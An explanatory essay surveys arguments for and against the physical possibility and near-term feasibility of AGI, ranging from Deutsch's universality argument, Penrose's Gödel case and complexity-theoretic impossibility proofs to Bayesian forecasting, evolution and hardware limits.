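The most modest version of the argument appears in *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article in The Independent by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" in ways that compute better than human brains do. Strictly, this means only that physicists know of no obstacle. The claim is a single sentence in a warning about the risks of AI, and the article does not develop it.

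David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, had gone further two years earlier. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can reproduce the behavior of any physical object to any level of detail.

The philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Chalmers concluded that such AI will exist before long, by which he meant within centuries, "absent defeaters" such as a catastrophe or a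 deliberate ban. This is a claim about feasibility as well as physical possibility.

These arguments rely on three different grounds.

| Ground | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No known law forbids AGI | AGI is consistent with present physics | Whether an undiscovered law forbids it |
| The human brain exists | Ordinary matter can produce general intelligence | Whether anything except a living brain can do so |
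| Universal computers can simulate physical systems | Some computer program could do what a brain does | Whether this holds for everything in the brain, and how much time and memory the program would need |

The argument from the brain is the most secure of these, because a law of physics that forbade general intelligence would also forbid human beings. But brains grow, and someone could believe that only living cells can produce general intelligence. Deutsch appeals to the universality of computation to try to rule that out.

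### Deutsch's argument in steps

Written out as premises and conclusions, Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a physical system that obeys the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as accurately as desired.
3. So a universal computer could simulate a human brain, including how it would respond to anything its owner might see or hear.
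4. General intelligence lies in what a system does, not in what it is made of.
5. So a universal computer with the right program would have general intelligence.

The simulated brain only shows that at least one suitable program exists. The argument doesn't require anyone to build AGI this way, and there may be much simpler programs.

The philosopher John Searle challenged the idea that intelligence lies in what a system does. He pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, so a simulated mind might not think. He also noted that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and he saw the computer as another such metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor.

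Rapaport (2024) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that a simulation can also be the real thing when the process consists of handling information. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. If a simulated brain wrote a correct proof or diagnosed a disease, the result would be as useful as a person's, and that is enough for AGI. Whether the simulation would have experiences is a separate question.

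### The physical Church–Turing principle

The premise about simulation is called the physical Church–Turing principle. In a 1937 paper, Alan Turing described a simple universal machine and argued that it could carry out any step-by-step procedure. He had to appeal partly to intuition, because mathematicians had no exact definition of such a procedure. In 1985, Deutsch observed that every computation is a physical process and turned Turing's idea into a claim about nature: "Every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer. Physicists can hope to derive this version from the laws of physics.

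Nobody has yet proved the principle, and Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains that it probably needs two changes before anyone can. One is to require a simulation to be as close as desired instead of perfect, because quantities such as position vary continuously in the known laws, while a digital computer stores a limited number of digits.

The other change is to allow quantum computers, which matters for speed. An ordinary computer generally needs 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* quantum particles that each have two possible states. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer avoids this problem by using quantum particles itself. An ordinary computer could eventually simulate anything a quantum computer can, so Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on quantum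 computers.

Physicists have made partial progress toward proving that a computer could simulate any physical process. According to a Scientific American article from about a decade ago, John Preskill and his collaborators showed how quantum computers could efficiently simulate several simple relatives of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. They had not done this for the Standard Model itself. The article's author knew of no complete analysis for general relativity. Without a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, nobody can be sure that a computer could simulate, for example, an evaporating black hole.

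These gaps matter little for brains, unless brains depend on physics that nobody has discovered. Physicists have very thoroughly tested the equations that govern warm, wet collections of atoms like the brain. Molecules constantly jostle nerve cells at random, so thinking cannot depend on the exact position of every atom, and a simulation would gain nothing from being much finer than this noise.

Physics also seems to limit how much information an object can contain. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound that implies an object with the mass and size of a human brain can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. No computer could store that much, but for an argument about possibility, the number only has to be finite.

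The principle is therefore unproved in general but well supported for objects like brains. Anyone who denies that it applies to brains should be able to say what the brain does that a computer could not simulate. Roger Penrose has given the most detailed answer.

### Penrose's case that understanding is not computable

Penrose, a mathematical physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, *F*, that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, *G*, that is true but that *F* cannot prove. Penrose then argues by contradiction:

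1. Suppose that some system *F* can prove exactly those statements that mathematicians can recognize as true.
2. Mathematicians can see that *F* is reliable, and therefore consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, they can then see that *G* is true.
4. But *F* cannot prove *G*, so mathematicians can recognize a truth that *F* cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.

If this is right, no program can match human understanding, because every program corresponds to some such system.

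Most logicians reject the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, mathematicians would have to know that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent. That system might be too complicated for them to recognize as their own, let alone check. Mathematicians have also trusted systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. The theorem is therefore compatible with the mind being a program that cannot verify its own consistency.

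Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to believe that the most difficult mathematics requires an ability that computers lack. It does not refute Penrose, because a formal system can produce a computer-checked proof.

If understanding isn't computable but all known physics is, the brain must use unknown physics. Penrose looks for it where quantum mechanics meets gravity. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that the crucial events happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Matter there could enter a superposition, a quantum combination of two arrangements at once. Penrose thinks gravity makes a superposition collapse by itself after a time of roughly

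t = ħ ÷ E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. On this theory, the collapses produce moments of consciousness, and no computer could calculate their outcomes. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) list the more conventional view, that consciousness arose through ordinary physical processes as brains evolved, as just one of three possibilities.

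Superpositions are fragile, however. Nearby ions and water molecules quickly disturb them, a process called decoherence. In 2000, Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Nerve cells need about a thousandth of a second to fire, so the superposition would disappear too soon by a factor of

10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion

Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had not modeled the process they proposed. Using their own assumptions, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still far shorter than the roughly 0.025 seconds the theory originally called for, and they suggested further kinds of shielding to make up the difference. Deutsch also considers quantum computing an implausible explanation of the brain's special abilities, and says most researchers in the quantum theory of computation agree.

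Tegmark's calculation is good evidence against the proposed mechanism, but not against the argument from Gödel. The reply about consistency is more important, because without the Gödel argument there is little reason to look for non-computable physics in the brain.

Even if Penrose were right on every point, the laws of physics would still allow AGI. Engineers would have to build a device that uses the same non-computable process as the brain, instead of writing a program for an ordinary computer.

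### Is the brain too complex for mathematics?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without any new physics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport reconstructs their argument, the core of which is:

1. Engineers can create human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software.
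2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain will behave.
3. The brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot provide such a model of a complex system.
4. So AGI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one with several features that standard models can't handle. For example, averaging its behavior over time or space loses essential information, and its next step depends on more than the last one or two. They argue that statistical models, including neural networks, therefore cannot fit its behavior. Even turbulence, which they call one of the simplest complex systems, is hard to calculate exactly.

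Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Their evidence is that no *known* mathematics models complex systems well enough, but their conclusion requires that no *possible* mathematics could. Turing proved a result of the second kind when he showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever (the halting problem). Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof of their own. They acknowledge that mathematicians will discover new types of models, but rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a big enough advance. Yet experts on complex systems whom they cite elsewhere call such systems "algorithmic".

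The comparison with perpetual motion fails for the same reason. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, but Landgrebe and Smith do not identify a law that AGI would break.

They also require too much of a model. People act on incomplete and often mistaken ideas about the world, and Rapaport sees no reason why AGI must do better. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. AGI has to fall within the range of human ability, and copying a particular brain is only one way to achieve that.

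Landgrebe and Smith's best point is that an approximate model of a complex system drifts away from the real system exponentially fast. This is more naturally a claim about the model's accuracy than about how hard it would be to compute, which is how Rapaport treats it. If an error of one part in a billion doubles every second, after 30 seconds it is as large as the quantity itself, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. A simulated brain might therefore soon stop matching the person it copied.

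An approximate simulation of a person could be intelligent without matching that person's exact thoughts. A weather simulation cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now, yet the weather it produces for that day is realistic. Similarly, two perfect copies of a person would soon think different thoughts, and both would still be intelligent. The simulation has to behave like a person, which is much easier than predicting what a particular person will do.

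LLMs have undermined Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language. They thought nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. LLMs, trained on data that people were able to collect, still make mistakes but respond appropriately in a very wide range of conversations. Rapaport himself was unimpressed by LLMs in 2024 and wrote that they only appear to understand, remember and reason, but he added that nobody has shown the missing abilities to be uncomputable.

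### Critics who think the mind is not wholly physical

Other critics reject the premise that the brain's physics explains everything the mind does. In Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* (2019), the engineer Eric Holloway complains that many arguments for human-level AI assume materialism, the view that only matter exists, without proving it.

Holloway is right that physics has not proved materialism, but AGI may be possible even if materialism is false. If a nonphysical mind affects what people do, it has to move particles somewhere in the brain in ways the known laws do not predict. Nobody has found such an effect, although nobody has tracked every particle in a living brain. If the mind has no effect on particles, a machine without such a mind could do the same work. Chalmers, for example, doubts that physics can fully explain consciousness but still expects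 human-level AI, because his argument for it concerns behavior.

Mind Matters also concedes that a finite string of symbols could describe everything a person does, since the physical world is, as far as we know, finite and discrete. A program could print that string, but Holloway reasonably denies that this would be intelligence, since a video recording does much the same. Storing an answer to everything a person might say wouldn't help either, because there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible messages of 1,000 characters, even using only letters and spaces. The important question is whether a much shorter program could behave suitably in new situations.

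Holloway suspects it could not, because the mind might be a "halting oracle", something that can solve the halting problem. As evidence, he points out that programmers reliably choose programs that stop when they should, and that nobody had fully automated programming.

Programmers can usually tell without an oracle that their programs will stop, because they mostly write programs whose structure makes this clear. But they can't tell for some short programs that are hard to analyze. For example, a program could check every even number above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. A halting oracle could immediately determine whether this program ever stops. Mathematicians could not answer that question for well over two centuries after Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed the underlying problem in 1742.

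Holloway argues that a list of which programs halt remains uncomputable even with infinitely many entries removed. That is true of some such lists but not others. For example, a computer can easily produce the list for programs without loops or other repetition, because they all halt. The point about automation has also weakened since 2019, because AI systems now write large amounts of working software.

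### Possible, but with no sign of being imminent

Deutsch is more certain than most people that AGI is possible, but he has consistently doubted that it is near. In 2012, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said in a later talk that AGI was inevitable but very hard, and that there was no sign that it was imminent.

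Deutsch distinguishes sharply between AI and AGI. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he explains that programmers improved chess programs by narrowing the programs' search to moves that serve a fixed goal. An AGI would be able to lose interest in winning, or invent a different game. He concludes that developers cannot reach AGI by training a program to meet a testable objective, because an AGI would have to choose and revise objectives.

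LLMs have not changed his mind. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview apparently from September 2025, he said that they make him perhaps twice as fast at writing and are going in "a great direction", but almost the opposite direction from AGI. He described AGI as the one kind of program that we don't understand even in principle, and said that he saw "no sign" of such an understanding "at the moment". He would count a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is as a sign.

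Deutsch accepts that a machine's achievements could show that AGI had arrived. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 do not meet that standard, because OpenAI chose the problems.

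His most recent public contribution seems to be a discussion on July 30, 2026, which the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists as "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". The title suggests that he still doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI.

Deutsch's skepticism about timing is much weaker than his argument from universality. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it, so building AGI may not require one. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch considers whether AGI could evolve in a virtual environment, and his main objection is that the experiment would be immoral. His standard for AGI is also stricter than most forecasters', since he thinks any AGI would be a person with goals of its own.

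In 2012, Deutsch thought it plausible that AGI was a single idea away, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Universality can't be used to predict when someone might have that idea. The laws of physics were the same in 1950, when Turing believed that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

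## Why the absence of a known physical limit is weak evidence of feasibility

Physics permits many things that nobody has built and perhaps nobody ever will, such as a road tunnel from London to New York. If Deutsch's argument from universality is right, physics also permits AGI, but that does not imply any particular arrival date.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and therefore that a machine could think in principle, but they deny that this makes AGI feasible. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that "possible in principle bakes no bread" and that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

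### How much a forecast should move

Bayes' rule measures how much an observation should change someone's mind about a claim. It compares how likely the observation would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that someone will build AGI within a set period, then learns that physicists know of no barrier to it. If someone is going to build AGI, there is no barrier to find. If nobody builds it in that time, there is still, say, a 90% chance that physicists would know of no barrier, because most projects that miss a deadline fail for other reasons. The new probability is

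(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 22%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the forecast barely moves. The same observation can be much stronger evidence about whether AGI is possible at all. Splitting the 80% into two parts, again with illustrative numbers, shows this.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of seeing no known barrier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
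| Someone builds AGI in the period | 20% | 100% | 21.7% |
| AGI is possible, but nobody builds it in the period | 70% | 100% | 76.1% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 20% | 2.2% |

The odds that AGI is possible rise from 9:1 to 45:1. The probability that it is impossible falls by 7.8 percentage points, but 6.1 of those points shift to the hypothesis that AGI is possible and nobody builds it in time.

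The 20% in the last row is the most debatable number. A commenter in the forum thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* argues for keeping it low, because we usually discover that something is impossible by finding a principle that forbids it, and it is hard to think of one that would forbid AGI but allow brains and computers. Someone who agrees with Penrose that the brain uses unknown physics would choose a higher number, because present physics would then not reveal the barrier. At 80%, the chance that AGI is impossible would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

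The starting probabilities matter too. Someone who began 60% sure that AGI was impossible, and gave 20% to each of the other two hypotheses, would end up with a 38% chance of AGI in the period. The argument from physics is therefore worth making to people who think machines cannot have general intelligence. It is of little use to forecasters who already think machines can, and they produce most published forecasts.

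### Four technologies that physics allows

Interstellar travel is physically possible but far from feasible. Voyager 1 moves at about 17 kilometers per second, a speed at which it would take roughly 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. In the 1970s, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a much faster uncrewed ship, Daedalus, which would reach Barnard's Star, six light-years away, in about 50 years. It would need 50,000 tonnes of fusion fuel, including helium-3 that robots would have to collect from Jupiter's atmosphere. The design was meant to respect the laws of physics, but half a century later nobody has built the engine.

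The dispute over molecular assemblers began with a claim much like the one that physics does not forbid AGI. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman said that the principles of physics do "not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by guiding reactive molecules into place. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit where they were needed and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

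Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and pointed out that every living cell contains a kind of assembler, the ribosome, which builds proteins by following genetic instructions. Smalley answered in 2003 that this biological machinery works in water and cannot make things such as steel or silicon chips. The ribosome shows that some molecular machines can build things, but not that Drexler's more general machine would work. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could eventually do.

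The brain is a closer match to AGI than the ribosome is to Drexler's assembler, because the brain already does the cognitive work AGI would have to do, and only the material and method would differ.

Fusion power has an even more obvious existence proof in the Sun. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no commercial power station yet runs on fusion. The Sun confines its fuel with its enormous gravity, so engineers can learn little from it about confining fuel in a building.

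People had watched birds fly for thousands of years before the Wright brothers succeeded in December 1903, and the proof that flight was possible was just as good in 1503. Flight became feasible because engineers had measured how wings behave, learned to control gliders, and built engines light enough to carry.

About ten weeks before that flight, *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. It based this partly on how long evolution might need to give a bird wings, which was a bad guide to how quickly engineers could solve the same problem.

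These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often technologies that physics permits get built. But they do show that an existence proof can be available for a very long time before anyone can say whether the technology is ten years away or a thousand.

### What evolution adds

Supporters of AGI can reply that the brain provides evidence of feasibility beyond the absence of a known physical limit, and cite Chalmers's argument from evolution. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of this argument.

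The first version infers that the problem cannot be extremely difficult if a blind process solved it. This requires some separate reason to think that engineers are good at problems of this kind. The second version is that engineers could repeat evolution on a computer, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing that would take. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with a very simple model that needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take

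10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. If computers kept becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, closing that gap would take about 140 years (21 × 6.7).

Programmers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so they doubted that the second version would work.

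Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not an extraordinary fluke, but we cannot infer this from our existence alone. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is filtered by the need for someone to observe it.

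### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two leading approaches. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some group, such as all humans. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's own existence also favors hypotheses in which more observers exist.

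In their example, a fair coin determines how many people are created. Heads produces ten people and tails produces a thousand, each alone in a numbered room.

| Assumption | Before people learn their room number | After someone learns that their number is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely as tails |
| SIA | Tails is 100 times as likely as heads | Heads and tails are equally likely |

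Under SSA, learning the room number favors heads because everyone has a low number if the coin lands heads, but only 1% do if it lands tails. Under SIA, this exactly cancels the earlier preference for tails.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it rarely evolves, because many more planets would then contain observers like us. Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely would now consider the first about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even biological evidence that favored the second by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference.

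Such a strong conclusion about biology is suspicious when it relies on almost no biological evidence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that such a world exists. Shulman and Bostrom note that defenders of SIA may accept such results.

All observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether evolving it was easy or hard, so under SSA this fact alone is not evidence either way. The case then depends on details of evolution that observers were not guaranteed to see.

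### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestry, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. If complex brains also evolved independently in other branches of life (convergent evolution), they are less likely to have required extraordinary luck.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* that vertebrates, cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses)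 and arthropods such as insects evolved complex brains independently. They link these brains to a few traits that help animals use vision to control precise movement.

However, all these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so the evolution of nervous systems may have been the unlikely step. The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's might also be very hard, since we know of only one species that has taken it. But that is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche, and no other hominin survives.

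The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth took about 80% of its habitable period to produce humans, if it has around a billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share that gets there this early is

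0.8ⁿ

For seven hard steps this is 21%, and for 20 steps it is about 1%. The model therefore makes hundreds of hard steps very unlikely. It also implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But the timing constrains how many hard steps there were much more than how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom use an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has an hour to pick several locks and we hear about it only if they succeed. A lock that would normally take a million years then looks much like one that would normally take ten hours, because both must have opened within the hour. One extremely lucky step in the evolution of the brain would therefore fit the evidence.

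Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the argument from evolution and that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) may support it moderately. Much of the remaining luck in the evolution of intelligence could also lie in steps that AI developers can skip, such as the origin of life. The brain is therefore considerably better evidence of feasibility than the absence of a known physical limit, but it doesn't show how many years engineers need.

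### A claimed proof that AGI is infeasible

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They used complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps is hopeless for large inputs, because even *n* = 100 would take about 10³⁰ steps.

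Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data consist of situations paired with ways that humans might behave in them, drawn from a probability distribution *D*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

P(A's behavior in situation s is one a human might show) ≥ c + ε(n)

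Here *c* is the success rate of choosing behaviors at random, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 ÷ nᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. These requirements are very weak, which is meant to make the proof more convincing.

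The proof connects Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single-bit answer, and must determine whether some short, fast program always predicts the answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable.

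They then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behavior.
2. Give that method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviors.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, almost certainly none does.
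5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything AI companies build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They grant that learning may work in very simple situations but argue that the resources it needs become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life.

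### What the proof assumes about human behavior

The main flaw is in the second step of the argument. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* changes meaning during the proof. It starts as the distribution of human behavior, but when Ingenia's method has to handle examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn how people behave and still fail on those artificial examples.

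The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions are not learnable. To reach the stronger conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing "AGI" in it with the task of classifying the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those images is intractable. But neural networks have done this well since 2012. The argument would even apply to learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above a certain level, which is trivial.

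Worst-case results concern the hardest examples of a problem, so they often don't show whether a particular example is hard. SAT, for instance, is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every SAT problem, but there is a fast method for formulas in which every condition involves at most two variables.

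The difficulty can also depend on the learner. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly picks positions in a string of bits and the other trains a neural network to tell whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. For long strings, the standard way of training neural networks fails. But a student who knows the rule has this form can find the positions with ordinary algebra, using not many more examples than there are bits. The student succeeds because of an inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain kinds of patterns.

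Human behavior has a lot of structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. For example, chess moves follow rules, and sentences mostly follow grammar. Children learn much of their behavior from examples, with help from a brain that evolution has already shaped. The proof gives no reason to think engineers can't find an equally good bias, though the way children learn doesn't show that they will.

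A learner also doesn't have to predict everything exactly. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that models handle complex data by using probability. For example, nobody without the key can predict the next letter of a well-encrypted message, but a model can learn that all the letters are about equally likely.

Some of the data might still be unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers people who encrypt messages with a secret key and leave the key out of the training data. No system could learn to predict those messages, but neither could another person, so the failure would not be interesting. To repair the proof, someone would have to find unlearnable behavior that matters and define "human-like" precisely enough for mathematics. Guerzhoy claims to show only that nobody has proved AGI intractable, not that it is tractable.

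Even a repaired proof might not apply to most forecasts. A Superhuman AI Researcher must produce good research, but it need not behave like a person. Claude found its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without needing to imitate a mathematician's habits.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds another difficulty for the broader claim that no physical process can efficiently produce beings with human-level language. Evolution did produce them, so if the claim is true, either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or a basic assumption of complexity theory, that P is not equal to NP, is false. A skeptic could choose the first option and appeal to the selection effect, since only planets where the unlikely event happened contain anyone to discuss it. But the skeptic would then be accepting a very large coincidence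 to defend an unproved limit on machines.

### What would be stronger evidence

Evidence moves a forecast when it is much more likely in a world where AGI is near than in one where it is not. Partial systems that keep improving can meet this standard. Suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing them if someone will build AGI within the period and a 30% chance if nobody will. The forecaster who began at 20% would then reach

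(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 40%

These figures are illustrative too, but the forecast has doubled, whereas the lack of a physical barrier raised it by less than two points.

In the 1890s, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in machines that could carry a person but had no useful engine. Those glides were much better evidence that powered flight was near than the existence of birds was, because they showed that people could solve part of the problem and left less of it to solve. The rapid improvement of AI on measured tasks is similar evidence about AGI.

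*The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* criticizes forecasts based on computing power alone. In one 1994 forecast, the brain had about a million times the power of a computer, and computers doubled in power every two years, so they would match the brain in about 40 years. Twenty doublings do give a factor of about a million, but such forecasts rarely include a reason to think that a computer with the brain's raw power would be intelligent. Better chips make AGI more feasible, but AGI also needs other parts that nobody has designed.

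Progress on the abilities that AI most clearly lacks, such as continuing to learn after training and learning from little data, would be better evidence than another high score on a test of something it already does well. A system that learned an unfamiliar job over several months, with no more help than a new employee gets, would considerably shorten the list of missing abilities. So would success at long, messy projects where nobody can quickly check the result.

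Fusion research shows that even steady improvement in the right measure can slow before reaching the goal. The best triple product, which combines the density and temperature of the fuel with how long it holds its heat, rose several thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. An observer in 1997 could reasonably have expected a power station within a couple of decades. Then progress slowed sharply, largely because the next big step required ITER, a still-unfinished machine so large and expensive that more than 30 countries had to share the cost. AI progress could also slow if the next improvement needs more chips or electricity than anyone can supply.

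## Limits of chips, memory and energy

Tim Dettmers thinks AI developers have almost run out of ways to get more computing power for their money. Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run with less memory. Dettmers's argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, is mostly about cost, although the title sounds like a claim about what is possible.

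### Why Dettmers expected scaling to stop

His argument has five steps:

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with them, and the cost of moving data rises with the square of the distance.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with moving data, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area.
3. GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from "one-off features" that engineers cannot repeat.
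4. Steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. If one step takes ten times as much compute, three steps take a thousand times as much.
5. Better GPUs used to offset that growth. Now developers have to pay for all of it, so scaling can continue for only one or two more years.

Larger caches, the small memories close to a chip's processing units, are slower than smaller ones that use the same technology because the data sit farther away. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ calculations per second but could not supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy.

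Smaller number formats are an example of a one-off gain. Developers once stored each number in a neural network in 32 bits and now often use 16, 8 or even 4. Each halving lets a chip move about twice as many numbers per second. But after 4 bits only two more halvings are possible, which would leave each number with just two possible values.

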